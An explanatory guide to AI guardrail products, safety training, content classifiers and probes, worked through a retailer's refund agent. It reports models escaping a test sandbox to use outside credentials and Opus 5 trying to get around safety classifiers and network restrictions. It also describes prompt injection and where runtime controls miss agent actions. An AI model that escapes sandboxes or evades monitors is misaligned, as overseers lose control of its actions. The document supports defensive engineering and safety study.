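# Guardrail products and model safety training: how runtime enforcement, logging and red-teaming fit together

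## What is a guardrail product, and where does it sit?

A guardrail product is software that checks an AI model's inputs, outputs or planned actions while the system is running, and can allow, block, alter or escalate them. Companies install these products when they build on a foundation model, a large general-purpose AI model that another company has usually trained. The same market includes tools that record what a system did and tools for red-teaming, which means attacking a system, with permission, to find its failures before others do.

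Several parties are involved in such a system. The provider trains the foundation model and offers access to it or to its weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves. The deployer uses the model in its own product or work. The user writes to that product, often without knowing which model answers. A guardrail vendor sells checks or offers them as free software. The deployer often rents the model through a cloud platform, such as Amazon's AWS or Microsoft's Azure, which adds its own filters.

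Deployers usually get a model that has already had safety training, which changes its weights so that it declines harmful requests and follows legitimate instructions, but whether it comes with filters depends on how they get it. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran and colleagues, 2025) notes that most closed models served over the internet have some built-in filtering of inputs and outputs. Developers who use an open model, one whose weights anybody can download, have to do more of the filtering themselves. The paper came out of a meeting of some 45 researchers and practitioners, and it treats safety as a property of the whole system at least as much as of the model.

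### One email through a retailer's assistant

Take an online retailer whose support assistant reads customers' emails, looks up orders and may issue refunds of up to $100. The assistant is an agent, a system in which a model takes actions through software tools. The retailer has written a system prompt, the standing instructions that come before each customer's message. It also runs a harness, the program that passes text to the model and carries out the model's tool calls. A tool call is a structured request to run a function, such as issuing a refund. One morning a customer writes that a $38 kettle has arrived cracked and that she would like her money back. Something could stop or change the request at any of these places:

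| Place | Who controls it | What it works on |
|---|---|---|
| The trained model | Provider | The system prompt, the email and everything else in the conversation |
| The provider's filters | Provider | Text entering and leaving the model |
| The cloud platform's filters | Platform, with some settings for the retailer | The same text, and on some platforms tool calls and their results |
| The retailer's content guardrail | Retailer | Whatever text the retailer sends to it |
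| The check before a tool call | Retailer | The function's name and values: order number, amount, currency |
| The operating system | Whoever runs the machine | Files, processes and network connections |

The email arrives at the retailer's own software, where a content guardrail can check it before the model receives it. A content guardrail checks text or images going into or coming out of a model. AWS's *How Amazon Bedrock Guardrails works* describes the sequence for Amazon's product. The service checks the email against each policy the retailer has switched on (harmful content, forbidden topics, personal data, particular words), in parallel to save time. If the email triggers a policy, the customer receives a message the retailer wrote beforehand, and the retailer pays for the check but not for the model. Otherwise the model answers, and the service checks the answer too, then passes it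 on, masks part of it or replaces it.

The platform may add filters that the retailer didn't ask for. Microsoft assigns a default guardrail to models on its Foundry service, and only customers with Microsoft's approval may switch it off for models that Azure sells directly. The provider can filter the same traffic again. The model then processes the email and may refuse the request because of its training, though an email about a cracked kettle should trigger neither the filters nor a refusal.

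The model's first output is a tool call to look up order 4417. Because the call names a specific order, an action guardrail, which decides whether an agent may carry out a proposed action, could compare the sender's address with the one on the order. The harness then runs the look-up and feeds the record back to the model. That record is also text and may include a note from the courier. Microsoft offers scanning of tool calls and tool responses as a preview feature for agents built in its own agent service. However, a guardrail that the retailer assigns to the agent completely replaces the model's guardrail. If the retailer's version covers only the incoming email and the outgoing reply, nothing scans the order record.

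Now the model requests a refund of $38. Uchibeke (2026), whose company develops checks of this kind, gives a sample policy for this step in *Before the Tool Call*. The call must contain an amount, a currency and a reason code. The system denies the call if the amount exceeds the limit, if the currency or reason is not on the permitted list, or if it finds no policy for the call. No language model takes part in the decision, so with a $100 limit, a refund of $38 passes and one of $380 fails, whatever the email said. A per-refund limit would not stop ten refunds of $90 each, so the retailer would also want a daily cap.

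When the refund function runs, the operating system opens a network connection to the payment company. A check at this level has access to the address being contacted and the process making the connection, but not the order number or amount. Uchibeke similarly notes that sandboxes, closed-off environments that restrict which files and servers a program can reach, do not enforce spending limits or lists of permitted recipients.

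Watching the operating system is useful because an agent's actions may not pass through the tool-call check. *guardscope* (Toyoda, Leung and Bhuvaneswari U, 2026) counts 15 routes by which a model's decision can take effect, and works out which of them a control at each position would cover. In its simplest form, a gateway, which inspects network traffic between the harness and its tools, is certain to cover one route. The harness's own permission system covers five. A control in the kernel, the core of the operating system, could cover 13. Five of the 15 routes are not covered from any position outside the kernel.

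Coverage was lower in practice. When Toyoda and colleagues ran 15 test actions against ActPlane, a kernel-level control, it examined seven and missed eight, including all seven tool calls, because a kernel control covers only the events to which its developers have attached it. The test actions used only four of the 15 routes, so most of the map has been analysed but not tested. How much this matters to the retailer depends on what else the assistant can do. With two narrow tools, it has few other routes. If the retailer also let it run code, that code could open its own connections, which the refund check would not cover.

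Finally, the model drafts a reply, which the text filters check before it goes out. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces a new API targeting agentic AI workflows* (2026) introduced an interface that can run individual checks at any step of an agent's work, instead of a fixed set at the start and end of a conversation. The interface only returns scores, and the deployer's code determines whether to block, retry, log or continue.

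### Trained refusals, provider filters and chosen products

People use "guardrail" for all of these layers. *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (2026), for example, counts training methods as guardrails. In the narrower sense, a guardrail is a check outside the model's trained behaviour. This sense is more useful for a deployer because the broader one hides differences in who can change each layer.

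A trained refusal is text the model itself generates, saying that it cannot help. The retailer receives this behaviour with the model. It can influence the behaviour through the system prompt or choose another model, but it cannot edit the training of a model it reaches only through the provider's service. The training also doesn't contain the retailer's own rules, because hospitals and games studios use the same model.

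A provider's filter is a separate program that the provider runs alongside the model. A block by the filter and a refusal by the model can look alike to a customer, but they reach the retailer's software in different forms. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* describes these forms for its Claude models. A refusal written by the model arrives as ordinary text. When one of Anthropic's classifiers (models that sort text into categories) intervenes, the response ends with a code marking a refusal, and usually with the policy category behind it. Input that fails a validation check produces an error. The coded refusal counts as a successful response, so a retailer that monitors only error rates will miss it. The retailer also has to remove or reword the turn that triggered the classifier, or the refusals will continue.

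Provider filters can have consequences beyond a single message. According to OpenAI's *Safety checks*, the company sorts requests to GPT-5 and later models by risk, and if an organisation (here, the deployer) repeatedly reaches high thresholds, the company returns an error and sends a warning email. A few determined customers could therefore trigger errors and warnings for the shop's account.

The products a deployer chooses are the only layer it can fit to its own business, and the provider does not do that work for it. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* says that developers of agents that take sensitive security actions should review every proposed tool call against the approved scope, set independent limits on file and network access, and keep logs. OpenAI describes this review as separate from its own safeguards. The platform's default filter falls between the categories, because the platform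 imposes it but the customer can adjust it.

### Four different problems

Several things can go wrong in the retailer's inbox, and a check that deals with one may do nothing for another.

A jailbreak is user input that gets a model to do something its safety training taught it to refuse. Suppose a customer who has bought cleaning products writes an email that gets a shop's assistant to explain how to make a poisonous gas from them. The assistant runs no tools and the shop loses no money. The harm is in the text, so the model's safety training and the text filters could prevent it, but a limit on refunds could not.

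In a prompt injection, someone plants instructions in material that the model reads, in order to redirect it. For example, a customer might unknowingly forward a delivery notice containing a line that tells the assistant to send her order history to an outside address. Red Hat, a business software company, attributes this weakness to language models taking in the developer's instructions and outside data as a single stream of text, with no built-in way to tell which part to obey.

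Vendors also use these terms differently. Red Hat's "prompt injection" includes hostile text from users themselves, whereas Microsoft separates user prompt attacks from indirect attacks. AWS offers separate checks for jailbreaks, prompt injection and prompt leakage, which is the extraction of the system prompt. The boundary between user attacks and indirect attacks is hard to draw when an assistant reads email, because one message may contain both the customer's request and text that somebody else wrote.

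An assistant can make a harmful mistake without any attacker involved. Suppose two customers have the same name, and the assistant refunds the wrong one. The amount is under $100, the assistant is allowed to make refunds, and the tool call is well formed. Sohail and Haider report this kind of error in *Bounded Autonomy for Enterprise AI* (2026), which tests their own control layer on a working business application. In 25 trials without that layer, the application's existing checks caught most unsafe actions, but two changes to the wrong record passed every check because the user had permission and the request was valid. They argue that asking the user which record they mean, or asking for confirmation before anything changes, can catch such a mistake. Two cases in a small trial by the system's designers are too few to show how often this happens, but they do show why a permission check can't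 rule it out.

Giving an assistant more access than it needs is a fault in the set-up. Suppose the retailer wrote the $100 limit into the system prompt but gave the assistant a payment credential with no limit. This usually does no harm, but a jailbreak, an injection or a misplaced decimal point could cost the retailer $4,000 instead of at most $100. The remedy, which security engineers call least privilege, is to give each component only the access its task requires. Red Hat warns that guardrails become brittle when the model holds broad, always-on credentials, and recommends that tools verify authorisation themselves rather than rely on the model.

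### The kinds of product

In November 2026, the online directory Agent Security Index listed 102 tools for securing agents, 42 of them open source. It uses the security industry's categories, with separate headings for gateways and agent identity. Broader categories are enough for a deployer deciding what to install.

Open-source toolkits let the retailer assemble checks in its own code. One is NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails. *Guardrail Types*, also from NVIDIA, lists the toolkit's rails for input, retrieved documents, the course of the conversation, tool calls and output, and describes input and output rails as the most common. Another toolkit, Guardrails AI, checks and corrects what enters and leaves a model.

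Cloud platform services, such as Amazon Bedrock Guardrails and the guardrails in Microsoft Foundry, come from the company that hosts the model. They do not always tie the customer to that host. AWS says its service also works with models from other companies, including OpenAI and Google.

Security suites come from companies that already sell network protection. Check Point AI Guardrails, formerly Lakera Guard, screens prompts, outputs and tool calls. F5 sells its AI Guardrails alongside a testing product, AI Red Team. F5 says that AI Red Team's findings feed back into the guardrail's policies and that the company adds more than 10,000 attack techniques a month (Help Net Security, *F5 targets AI runtime risk with new guardrails and adversarial testing tools*).

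Testing tools run a system against hostile or awkward inputs and report where it failed. They don't block anything in live traffic. In March 2026, OpenAI agreed to buy Promptfoo, a well-known testing tool, and build it into its platform for managing agents, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Buying AI Security Startup Promptfoo to Safeguard Agents* (2026). The deal would give a model provider ownership of a tool that deployers may use to test that provider's models.

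Tracing tools produce a trace, a linked record of the prompts, model outputs, tool calls and guardrail decisions in one run. Microsoft sells tracing as part of Foundry Control Plane, which also enforces runtime rules, so tracing and enforcement products overlap. AgentSight works from outside the agent's process and matches traffic to and from the model with operating system events.

A deployer that adds any of these depends on another supplier. In May 2026, an attacker published a malicious version of the Guardrails AI package. Anyone who installed that version on the day of its release may have been affected, according to NVD's *CVE-2026-45758*. In July, LLM Guard, an open-source scanner, stopped development. In September, Harvey, a company whose agents do legal work, took over Guardrails AI (Harvey, 2026).

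## What does safety training do, and what does it leave open?

Before the retailer installs any of these products, its assistant already declines some requests because the provider has trained the model to do so. A language model first learns to predict text from an enormous collection of documents, some of which contain dangerous instructions. In later safety training, the provider gives the model example requests with good answers, or scores the model's own answers, and adjusts the weights to make answers like the good ones more likely. The effect is spread over billions of weights, so nobody can find and edit a single rule about poisonous gas.

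### How safety behaviour enters the weights

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) goes back to a 2017 paper by Christiano and colleagues, and OpenAI used it in 2022 to train its InstructGPT models. The model writes several answers to the same request, and human raters choose the one they prefer. A second model, the reward model, learns from these choices to predict which answers people would favour. The first model then writes many more answers, the reward model scores them, and the training program adjusts the first model's weights so that its answers score higher. If the raters prefer a refusal to a recipe for poisonous gas, refusals of such requests become more common. This training can pull the model away from what it learned earlier, so developers often add a penalty for moving too far from the original model.

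People's choices are slow to collect and don't show the reasons behind them. Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, starts from a written list of principles. The model answers a request, criticises its answer against one of them, and rewrites it. Anthropic then trained the model on the results, using the model's own judgements to replace or supplement those of human raters. According to *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains*, both methods offer statistical rather than formal assurances, because the training examples cover only a tiny part of the conversations people might have with the model.

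OpenAI trained its o1 and o3 models with deliberative alignment, which teaches a model to reason about a safety policy before answering. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes two stages of training. In the first, OpenAI attaches the relevant policy to each request and tells a reasoning model to consult it before answering. A judge model that also has the policy discards examples with unsafe answers. OpenAI then trains on the remaining reasoning and answers but removes the policy from the requests, so the model learns to reproduce the relevant parts of the policy without being given it. In the second stage, reinforcement learning rewards the model for correctly refusing or complying.

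A model trained this way still had to choose between helping and refusing, and the choice depended heavily on what the user seemed to want. Yuan and colleagues show that o3 gave a full answer to a technical question about igniting fireworks, then refused to give the same information when the request was worded more suspiciously. Their alternative, safe completions, focuses on the answer instead of the user's apparent intent. The model can answer in full, give general guidance without the dangerous details, or decline and suggest something else.

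During reinforcement learning, each answer receives a safety score *s* and a helpfulness score *h*, both between 0 and 1, and the reward is their product:

*r* = *h* × *s*

Suppose a customer asks the shop's assistant about gases from cleaning products. The scores here are invented. A detailed recipe might be very helpful for the stated request (*h* = 1) but clearly unsafe (*s* = 0), so its reward would be 1 × 0 = 0. A bare refusal might get 0.2 × 1 = 0.2. A warning about which products to keep apart, without quantities or a procedure, might get 0.8 × 1 = 0.8. An answer with a minor violation might get 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. The training therefore favours the warning over the refusal and the recipe.

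OpenAI also had to rewrite its policy on wrongdoing. The test is now whether the answer would materially lower the barrier to harm, rather than whether the request seeks advice on something illegal. The model can answer a question about how car thieves work with a broad overview of well-known methods. If the user states an intention to hurt someone, the model should decline to give even general information that the policy would otherwise allow.

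To test safe-completion training, Yuan and colleagues trained two versions of a model similar to OpenAI's o4-mini that differed only in their safety training. They used about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT traffic and graded four answers to each. The safe-completion version was safer on dual-use prompts, which look legitimate but could be harmful if answered in detail. The two versions were about equally safe on plainly harmless and plainly malicious prompts. This is good evidence that the training method caused the improvement, though OpenAI wrote the policy, trained the models and ran the test.

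*DUAL-Bench* (2025), an outside test of models that take images as well as text, found few safe completions. The GPT-5 family had the highest rate, averaging 7.9%. Its smallest member reached 12.9% but was also the least stable when the inputs changed slightly. The larger models mostly either complied or refused. The two tests used different prompts and measures, so their results don't contradict each other, but a deployer shouldn't assume that a model trained for safe completions will usually give one.

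Another kind of training teaches models to follow an instruction hierarchy, which OpenAI researchers proposed in 2024. The provider's and deployer's instructions outrank the user's, and the model should not treat text from a tool or web page as orders. The training examples include conflicts between these levels, and the model learns to answer as if the conflicting lower-ranked instruction were absent. In the retailer's case, the assistant should ignore an instruction in a delivery notice to send out a customer's order history, because neither the retailer nor the customer asked for that.

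Current models combine these methods. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports rates of safe completion and describes reasoning as a way to make the model follow specific policies. OpenAI also trains Astra against GPT-Red, an automated attacker. In its own tests with GPT-Red, Astra resisted 99.79% of prompt injections in outside material, up from 96.23% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and 99.99% of users' attempts to override higher-ranked instructions. Because OpenAI uses the same approach to generate attacks for training and testing, these figures are weaker evidence of how well Astra resists attackers who work differently.

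Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 says that the company trained the model toward the values in Claude's constitution, Anthropic's current statement of principles. It also says that paid workers helped by choosing between answers, evaluating safety and attacking the model. Anthropic released two newer models, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, in November 2026. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger thezvi found no meaningful change in the card's training summary.

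### What training does better than a filter

A trained model can use the whole conversation when it chooses an answer, while a content guardrail may receive only one message. OpenAI tests Astra on conversations about self-harm and violence in which no single message reveals the danger, so the model has to recognize it across several turns. A filter that checks each message separately would have little evidence of the danger. The same context helps with harmless requests on sensitive subjects. In Anthropic's test of such requests, Opus 5 wrongly refused 0.09% of them without a system prompt.

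Training also affects every step of an agent's work. The retailer's assistant generates its look-up, refund request and reply from the same weights, so a tendency to avoid harmful actions can influence all three, even where there is no outside check. OpenAI therefore grades the model's intermediate actions as well as its final reply in its agent tests.

Finally, the trained behaviour needs no separate software. In *MMALIGNER*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) compare ways of protecting models that accept images. They find that outside guardrails need extra computing at every use, while methods that change the weights need none. This holds for training that directly changes how a model responds, but a model that reasons through a policy before answering still needs extra time and computing power to do so.

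### Facts that the model doesn't have

Safety training doesn't include the retailer's own rules, but the retailer can put them in the system prompt, and training on the instruction hierarchy makes the model more likely to follow them. Training also doesn't include the retailer's records, such as whether customer 812 has already had a refund this month. That information is in a database, and the model has it only if the harness supplies the record.

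Identity is harder, because anybody can write "I am the account holder" in an email. The model may find the claim plausible from the order number and the tone of the message, but neither proves who sent it. Yuan and colleagues describe the same problem with intent. A question about fireworks might come from a licensed technician or somebody planning an attack, and the wording alone may not show which. Safe completions reduce the harm of guessing wrong because both people get an answer without the dangerous details. However, the technician gets less than she needs.

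Providers deal with this by collecting information outside the model. OpenAI has trained Astra to apply stricter rules to users whom its systems flag as high-risk and to those it knows or predicts to be under 18. Without those flags, Astra would have to infer this from the conversation. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the two products are the same underlying model. Fable, which anyone can use, has strong safeguards outside the model for cybersecurity and biology. An organisation that wants Mythos has to apply through a verification programme, so Anthropic relies on people and records, rather than the model's judgement, to establish who should have fewer restrictions.

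A retailer can do the same on a smaller scale. If its login system has confirmed the customer's identity, the harness can restrict order look-ups to that customer's account, so the model doesn't need to assess whether the email is true.

### A tendency with no fixed boundary

Safety training makes unwanted behaviour less likely but not impossible. Anthropic tested Opus 5 with single harmful requests in 16 policy areas and seven languages, and 96.34% of its answers did not assist with the harm. At that rate, about 37 of every 1,000 harmful requests get some help. The rate of answers that did not assist was higher, at 98.54%, in Anthropic's app, where a system prompt adds safety instructions. Anthropic wrote these requests to test the model, so neither figure is an estimate for a shop's ordinary emails, most of which ask for nothing harmful.

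Testing a model on single requests can miss problems that appear in longer conversations. In Anthropic's child safety tests without a system prompt, Opus 5 gave a harmless answer to every single-turn request, but behaved appropriately from start to finish in 86% of multi-turn conversations. The two tests use different grading, so the drop does not measure exactly how much conversation length matters. Anthropic also reports that in several areas the failures were concentrated in requests with a seemingly benign framing.

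Attackers can also try again. In one of OpenAI's tests, Astra passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of a set number of attempts. Even a hypothetical model that resists each attempt 99% of the time would get through 100 independent attempts without a failure only about 37% of the time. Real attempts are not independent, because an attacker learns from each answer and some requests fail however often they are repeated. But a high score per attempt can still leave a persistent attacker with a fair chance of success.

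Whether a model refuses also depends on the form of the request. Zhang and colleagues gave models 972 unsafe requests, once as text alone and once as text with an image. Across four open models, the average refusal rate was 31.61 percentage points lower with the image. It fell by about 26 points for GPT-5.4-mini and 22 for Gemini-3-Flash, both closed models.

The researchers then looked for the cause inside the open models. Every input produces a pattern of internal activity. Unsafe text usually produced a pattern beyond a threshold at which the models refused, but unsafe requests with images mostly fell short of it. When the researchers artificially pushed the activity past the threshold, the models refused even harmless requests. The models could therefore still refuse, but the images had kept them from doing so. Refusal is a tendency in the sense that it depends on the pattern an input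 produces, and the same request can produce different patterns.

Newer models often behave better, but not on every measure. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Anthropic tested its models in more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox. The models could solve most of the scenarios only by escaping the sandbox. Mythos 5 used credentials or files outside it in 39% of the scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%, which is still more than 50 scenarios. Mythos 5.2 also said more often than earlier models that it suspected it was being tested, which Anthropic says makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict.

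By contrast, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that, without production safeguards, the model refused malicious requests in agent settings less often than any other model Anthropic evaluated. It also helped most often with legitimate and dual-use security work, which many customers would want. A retailer therefore can't assume that a newer model will refuse everything the old one refused, and should repeat its own tests before switching.

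### Fine-tuning and open weights

Deployers often fit a model to a task by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples. The retailer might fine-tune an open model on thousands of the shop's past email replies to customers so that the assistant writes in the same style. The emails are harmless, but training on them changes the same weights that the model's safety behaviour depends on.

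In *GR-SAP*, Fang, Zhou and Chen (2026) measured how fine-tuning on ordinary tasks affects a model's safety. They fine-tuned each of four open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights) on five tasks, including school maths, sentence completion and medical questions, and ran each experiment three times. Before and during training, they gave the models requests from four safety test sets, and a separate guardrail model judged whether the answers were harmful.

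On one test set, Llama 3 gave harmful answers to 10.50% of requests before fine-tuning. The rate rose to 21.48% after 3,000 steps of training on maths problems and to 22.88% after 7,000. The other models also became less safe as training went on.

One remedy is to mix some of the original safety examples into the new training data, but developers rarely publish them, even when they publish the weights. Only one of the four models, OLMo2, came with its training data. Fang and colleagues therefore had each model write safety-related questions and answer them. They filtered the questions and rewrote the unsafe answers, and the resulting examples made up 10% of the fine-tuning data. They compared this method with using public safety datasets, including BeaverTails. The table gives the average share of harmful answers after fine-tuning.

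| Model | Task data only | 10% BeaverTails | 10% self-generated safety data |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2 | 0.95% | 14.01% | 0.50% |
| Llama 3 | 6.28% | 31.60% | 0.58% |
| Qwen2.5 | 16.41% | 42.21% | 10.70% |
| Mistral | 45.54% | 43.42% | 13.68% |

The self-generated examples helped every model and usually reduced task accuracy by less than one point, although Mistral lost about nine points on one task and four on another. BeaverTails made three of the four models much worse. A deployer that adds a public "safety" dataset without testing the result could do more damage than the fine-tuning alone.

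The models in this experiment date from 2023 and 2024 and are much smaller than current leading ones, so the percentages may not apply to newer, larger models. The risk is still reason enough to rerun safety tests after any fine-tuning, including tests on subjects unrelated to the new task.

Fang and colleagues were trying to preserve safety behaviour. Once someone has downloaded a model's weights, the provider can't stop them from deliberately changing that behaviour through further training, and new safety updates don't reach copies that people already have. Zhang and colleagues retrained open models to make them safer, raising the average refusal rate for unsafe requests with images to 99% while reducing usefulness by less than 2%. Someone with the same access to the weights could undo this retraining.

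Outside guardrails don't solve the open-weight problem, because anyone who runs the model on their own computer can leave them out. Zhang and colleagues point out that trained-in safety is at least included in the weights. The retailer's customers, by contrast, can send emails but can't change the weights or remove the checks on its server, so the retailer's main concern is where its copy of the model came from and who has altered it since. A modified copy under a familiar name may have lost some of the original's safety training.

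### Should safety live inside the model?

*Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents both sides of this question for robots. On one view, developers should train safety into the way the model makes decisions. RLHF and Constitutional AI support this view, since both can substantially change a model's behaviour, and some researchers want to make safety a goal from the earliest stage of training. External rules can also be too crude. A filter that prevents collisions can't tell when handing someone a knife may be dangerous.

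Kim and colleagues accept that training improves typical behaviour, but object that it doesn't stop a bad decision, once made, from reaching the robot's motors. However good the training, the robot will meet situations its developers didn't foresee, and serious accidents are too rare to appear often in training data. They therefore want every command to pass through a separate layer that the model can't bypass. Engineers could inspect and update this layer without retraining the model.

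A safety layer outside the model can cause problems of its own. In an example from Kim and colleagues' position paper, a robot is carrying a hot pan when a child walks towards its path. A fixed rule against hot objects near children would make the robot stop and stand there holding the pan. In their design, the outside layer instead requires a wider distance from the child, perhaps 1 metre instead of 0.3, and the robot slows down and takes another route. The layer has to recognise both the child and the danger of the pan, which may require another foundation model. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that a second large model can add delay, and that the two models may make the same mistakes because they learned from similar data. The paper gives reasons for the design but reports no trial showing that it prevents accidents.

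The leading laboratories combine safety training with runtime monitoring. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) calls alignment, meaning the model's trained disposition to act as intended, the "primary lever" against misbehaviour by the company's models, and describes monitoring as an additional layer. Anthropic's monitoring of its own staff's use of Opus 5 shows why laboratories don't rely on training alone. In fewer than 0.01% of the outputs it monitored, the company found the model attempting to get around safety classifiers or network restrictions in order to finish the user's task. When an agent treats a restriction as an obstacle to its task, the restriction has to work without the agent's cooperation.

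The argument for an outside boundary is strongest when the rule is easy to state exactly, like the retailer's $100 refund limit. It is weaker for harmful text, because no numerical limit separates a useful warning about cleaning products from instructions for making toxic gas. The outside check therefore has to interpret the words too, usually with another trained model.

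## How does a content guardrail decide what to block?

Some outside checks don't need a second language model. For example, a few lines of ordinary code can find a payment card number. Interpreting a veiled threat may take a large model. In general, mechanisms that handle meaning better need more computation. Probes are an exception because they reuse computation the protected model has already done, but they need access to its internal activity.

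### Patterns and lists

Suppose a customer emails her card number to the retailer. A guardrail can find it with a regular expression, a short formula that describes the format of a string, such as 16 digits in groups of four. The guardrail takes in raw text and returns the matching characters with a type, such as "card number". It can also run a checksum, which tests whether the last digit is consistent with the others. Only about one in ten random 16-digit strings passes. The guardrail can similarly check text against lists of banned words or the names of unreleased products.

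These checks are fast and give the same result every time. However, they miss card numbers in formats nobody anticipated, and they can flag a 16-digit tracking number that happens to pass the checksum. Names and street addresses are harder to detect because they have no fixed format. *OneShield* (DeLuca, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes an IBM system that combines regular expressions and rules with light classifiers to find 13 types of personal information. The system can also compare text with documents that a company wants to protect, to catch copied passages.

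### Small trained classifiers

*A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (Islam and Surdeanu, 2026) contrasts two questions: "How to kill someone?" and "How to kill a computer process?" A list of banned words would flag both, but a trained classifier can learn to use the surrounding words to tell them apart. The classifier takes a message and usually outputs a score between 0 and 1, or one score for each category of harm.

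To train a classifier, a developer collects thousands of messages that people have labelled safe or unsafe under a policy. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) points out that the classifier never receives the policy itself. It infers the rules from what the unsafe messages have in common, so the developer has to retrain it when the policy changes.

Small classifiers can match much larger models on prompts like those they were trained on. The largest version of Islam and Surdeanu's classifier, with 304 million parameters, scored 87.5 out of 100 on test prompts from the public dataset used to train it. A model with 8 billion parameters and the same training data scored 86.8. On a second dataset, the small classifier scored 79.0 and the large model 82.1. On a third, made up of questions people put to a chatbot, the small classifier scored only 70.0. A retailer whose customers write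 differently from the people in the training data should expect a similar drop.

A deployer can reduce this problem by using its own traffic for training. IBM first trained a self-harm detector on posts from a Reddit forum, then ran it on logs of conversations with its models. People reviewed the messages it flagged, and IBM put the false alarms into a separate "neutral" category for the next round of training.

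Small classifiers are also fast, because they can process a message in a single pass instead of writing a verdict word by word. *GLiGuard* (Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues, 2026) presents a classifier with 0.3 billion parameters that checks for 14 categories of harm and 11 jailbreak strategies in one pass. The researchers, who work for its developer, Fastino Labs, report up to 17 times lower latency than guard models with 7 to 27 billion parameters, at similar accuracy.

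### Guard models with a fixed list of harms

A guard model is a language model fine-tuned to classify text instead of holding a conversation. The best-known examples are Meta's Llama Guard models. Others include WildGuard and Google's ShieldGemma. *GSPR* (2025) describes the usual arrangement, in which the guard model judges a prompt or an answer against a set of harm categories. It returns "safe" or "unsafe" and, if the text is unsafe, the category.

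Guard models build on general language training, so they handle paraphrase and implied meaning better than a word list does. Their weakness is that the developer chooses which harms they cover, rather than the deployer. For example, a guard model trained on categories such as violence and hate is not trained to flag the retailer's assistant for promising a customer a free kettle that the shop never agreed to give away.

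Some guard models let the deployer replace their list of categories. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) tests guard models against the rules of Bluesky, a social network. Llama Guard 4 normally applies its own categories, but the researchers could supply Bluesky's categories and definitions with each request. However, a model that accepts a new list may not follow it. *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026) tests image guardrails on pictures that one policy allows and another prohibits. Existing models often recognised the risky content but did not reliably adjust their verdicts to the policy.

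### Guard models that read a written policy

Other developers have trained guard models to apply whatever policy they receive. In October 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of open-weight models that take a policy and the text to check and return a conclusion with the reasoning behind it. The deployer can change a rule by editing the policy. OpenAI suggests this approach for new or subtle risks and for deployers with too few labelled examples to train a good classifier.

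Reasoning takes time, so some models make it optional. *DynaGuard* (Hoover, Baherwani and colleagues, 2025) and *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator* (2026) describe models that can give either a quick verdict or a verdict with an explanation. The model in *LPG* (2026) always analyses what the user wants, then selects the numbered rules that might apply, and then returns a verdict with the numbers of any broken rules. The deployer's code can then handle violations of each rule differently.

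OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* recommends writing a policy in four parts: instructions, definitions, criteria for what is and isn't a violation, and examples close to the boundary. The retailer could write a policy like this for its assistant's replies:

| Part | The retailer's text |
|---|---|
| Instructions | Check the draft reply. Return 0 if it breaks no rule, or 1 and the rule's number if it does. If it breaks both rules, return R2. |
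| Definitions | "Compensation" means money or goods beyond the price the customer paid. |
| Violations | R1: The reply promises compensation, or a refund of more than $100. R2: The reply accepts legal responsibility for an injury or damage. |
| Allowed | Apologies, refunds of up to $100, and explanations of how to make a claim. |
| Examples | "I've refunded your $38": 0. "I've refunded your $38, and a new kettle is on its way free of charge": 1, R1. "I'm sorry you were hurt. Here is how to make a claim": 0. "Our kettle burned you, and we are liable": 1, R2. |

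Suppose the assistant drafts this reply to the customer with the cracked kettle: "I'm sorry about that. You'll get your $38 back, and we'll send you another kettle as a gift." The guard model receives the policy and the draft, and should return the label 1 and R1. If the draft offered only the refund, the label should be 0. That would be true even if the payment had failed, because the guard model receives the text but not the payment record.

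The guide advises against words such as "generally" and "usually", which leave the boundary unclear. It also recommends sending ambiguous cases to a person. A policy can run to about 10,000 tokens (words or parts of words), but OpenAI's early tests suggest that 400 to 600 work best. Adding more policies to the same request slightly reduces accuracy.

OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) tests the models with several policies at once and counts an item as correct only if the model labels it correctly under every policy. By this strict measure, gpt-oss-safeguard-120b got 46.3% of items right, compared with 43.2% for GPT-5 in its reasoning mode. OpenAI also found that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of well-labelled examples can still do better.

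The reasoning isn't always reliable either. OpenAI warns that it can include invented material that doesn't reflect the policy, so a convincing explanation doesn't prove that the label is right. The text under review may also contain instructions aimed at the guard model. In one OpenAI test, the smaller model resisted 51.2% of users' attempts to override its system message. The model was acting as a chatbot in that test, which is not its intended use, so the figure may not apply when it classifies text.

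### Probes inside the model

As a language model processes each token, every layer produces a set of numbers called activations. A probe is a simple classifier that takes these numbers as its input and returns a score for harm. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, use a linear probe, which calculates

*p*ₜ = σ(*W* · *a*ₜ + *b*)

Here *a*ₜ stands for the activations at token *t*, *W* for a learned weight on each activation, and *b* for a learned constant. The function σ converts the result into a number between 0 and 1.

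The probe adds almost no computation because it uses activations the model has already computed. Cunningham and colleagues at Anthropic estimate that a probe on every layer of a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 calculations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion, more than 20,000 times as many.

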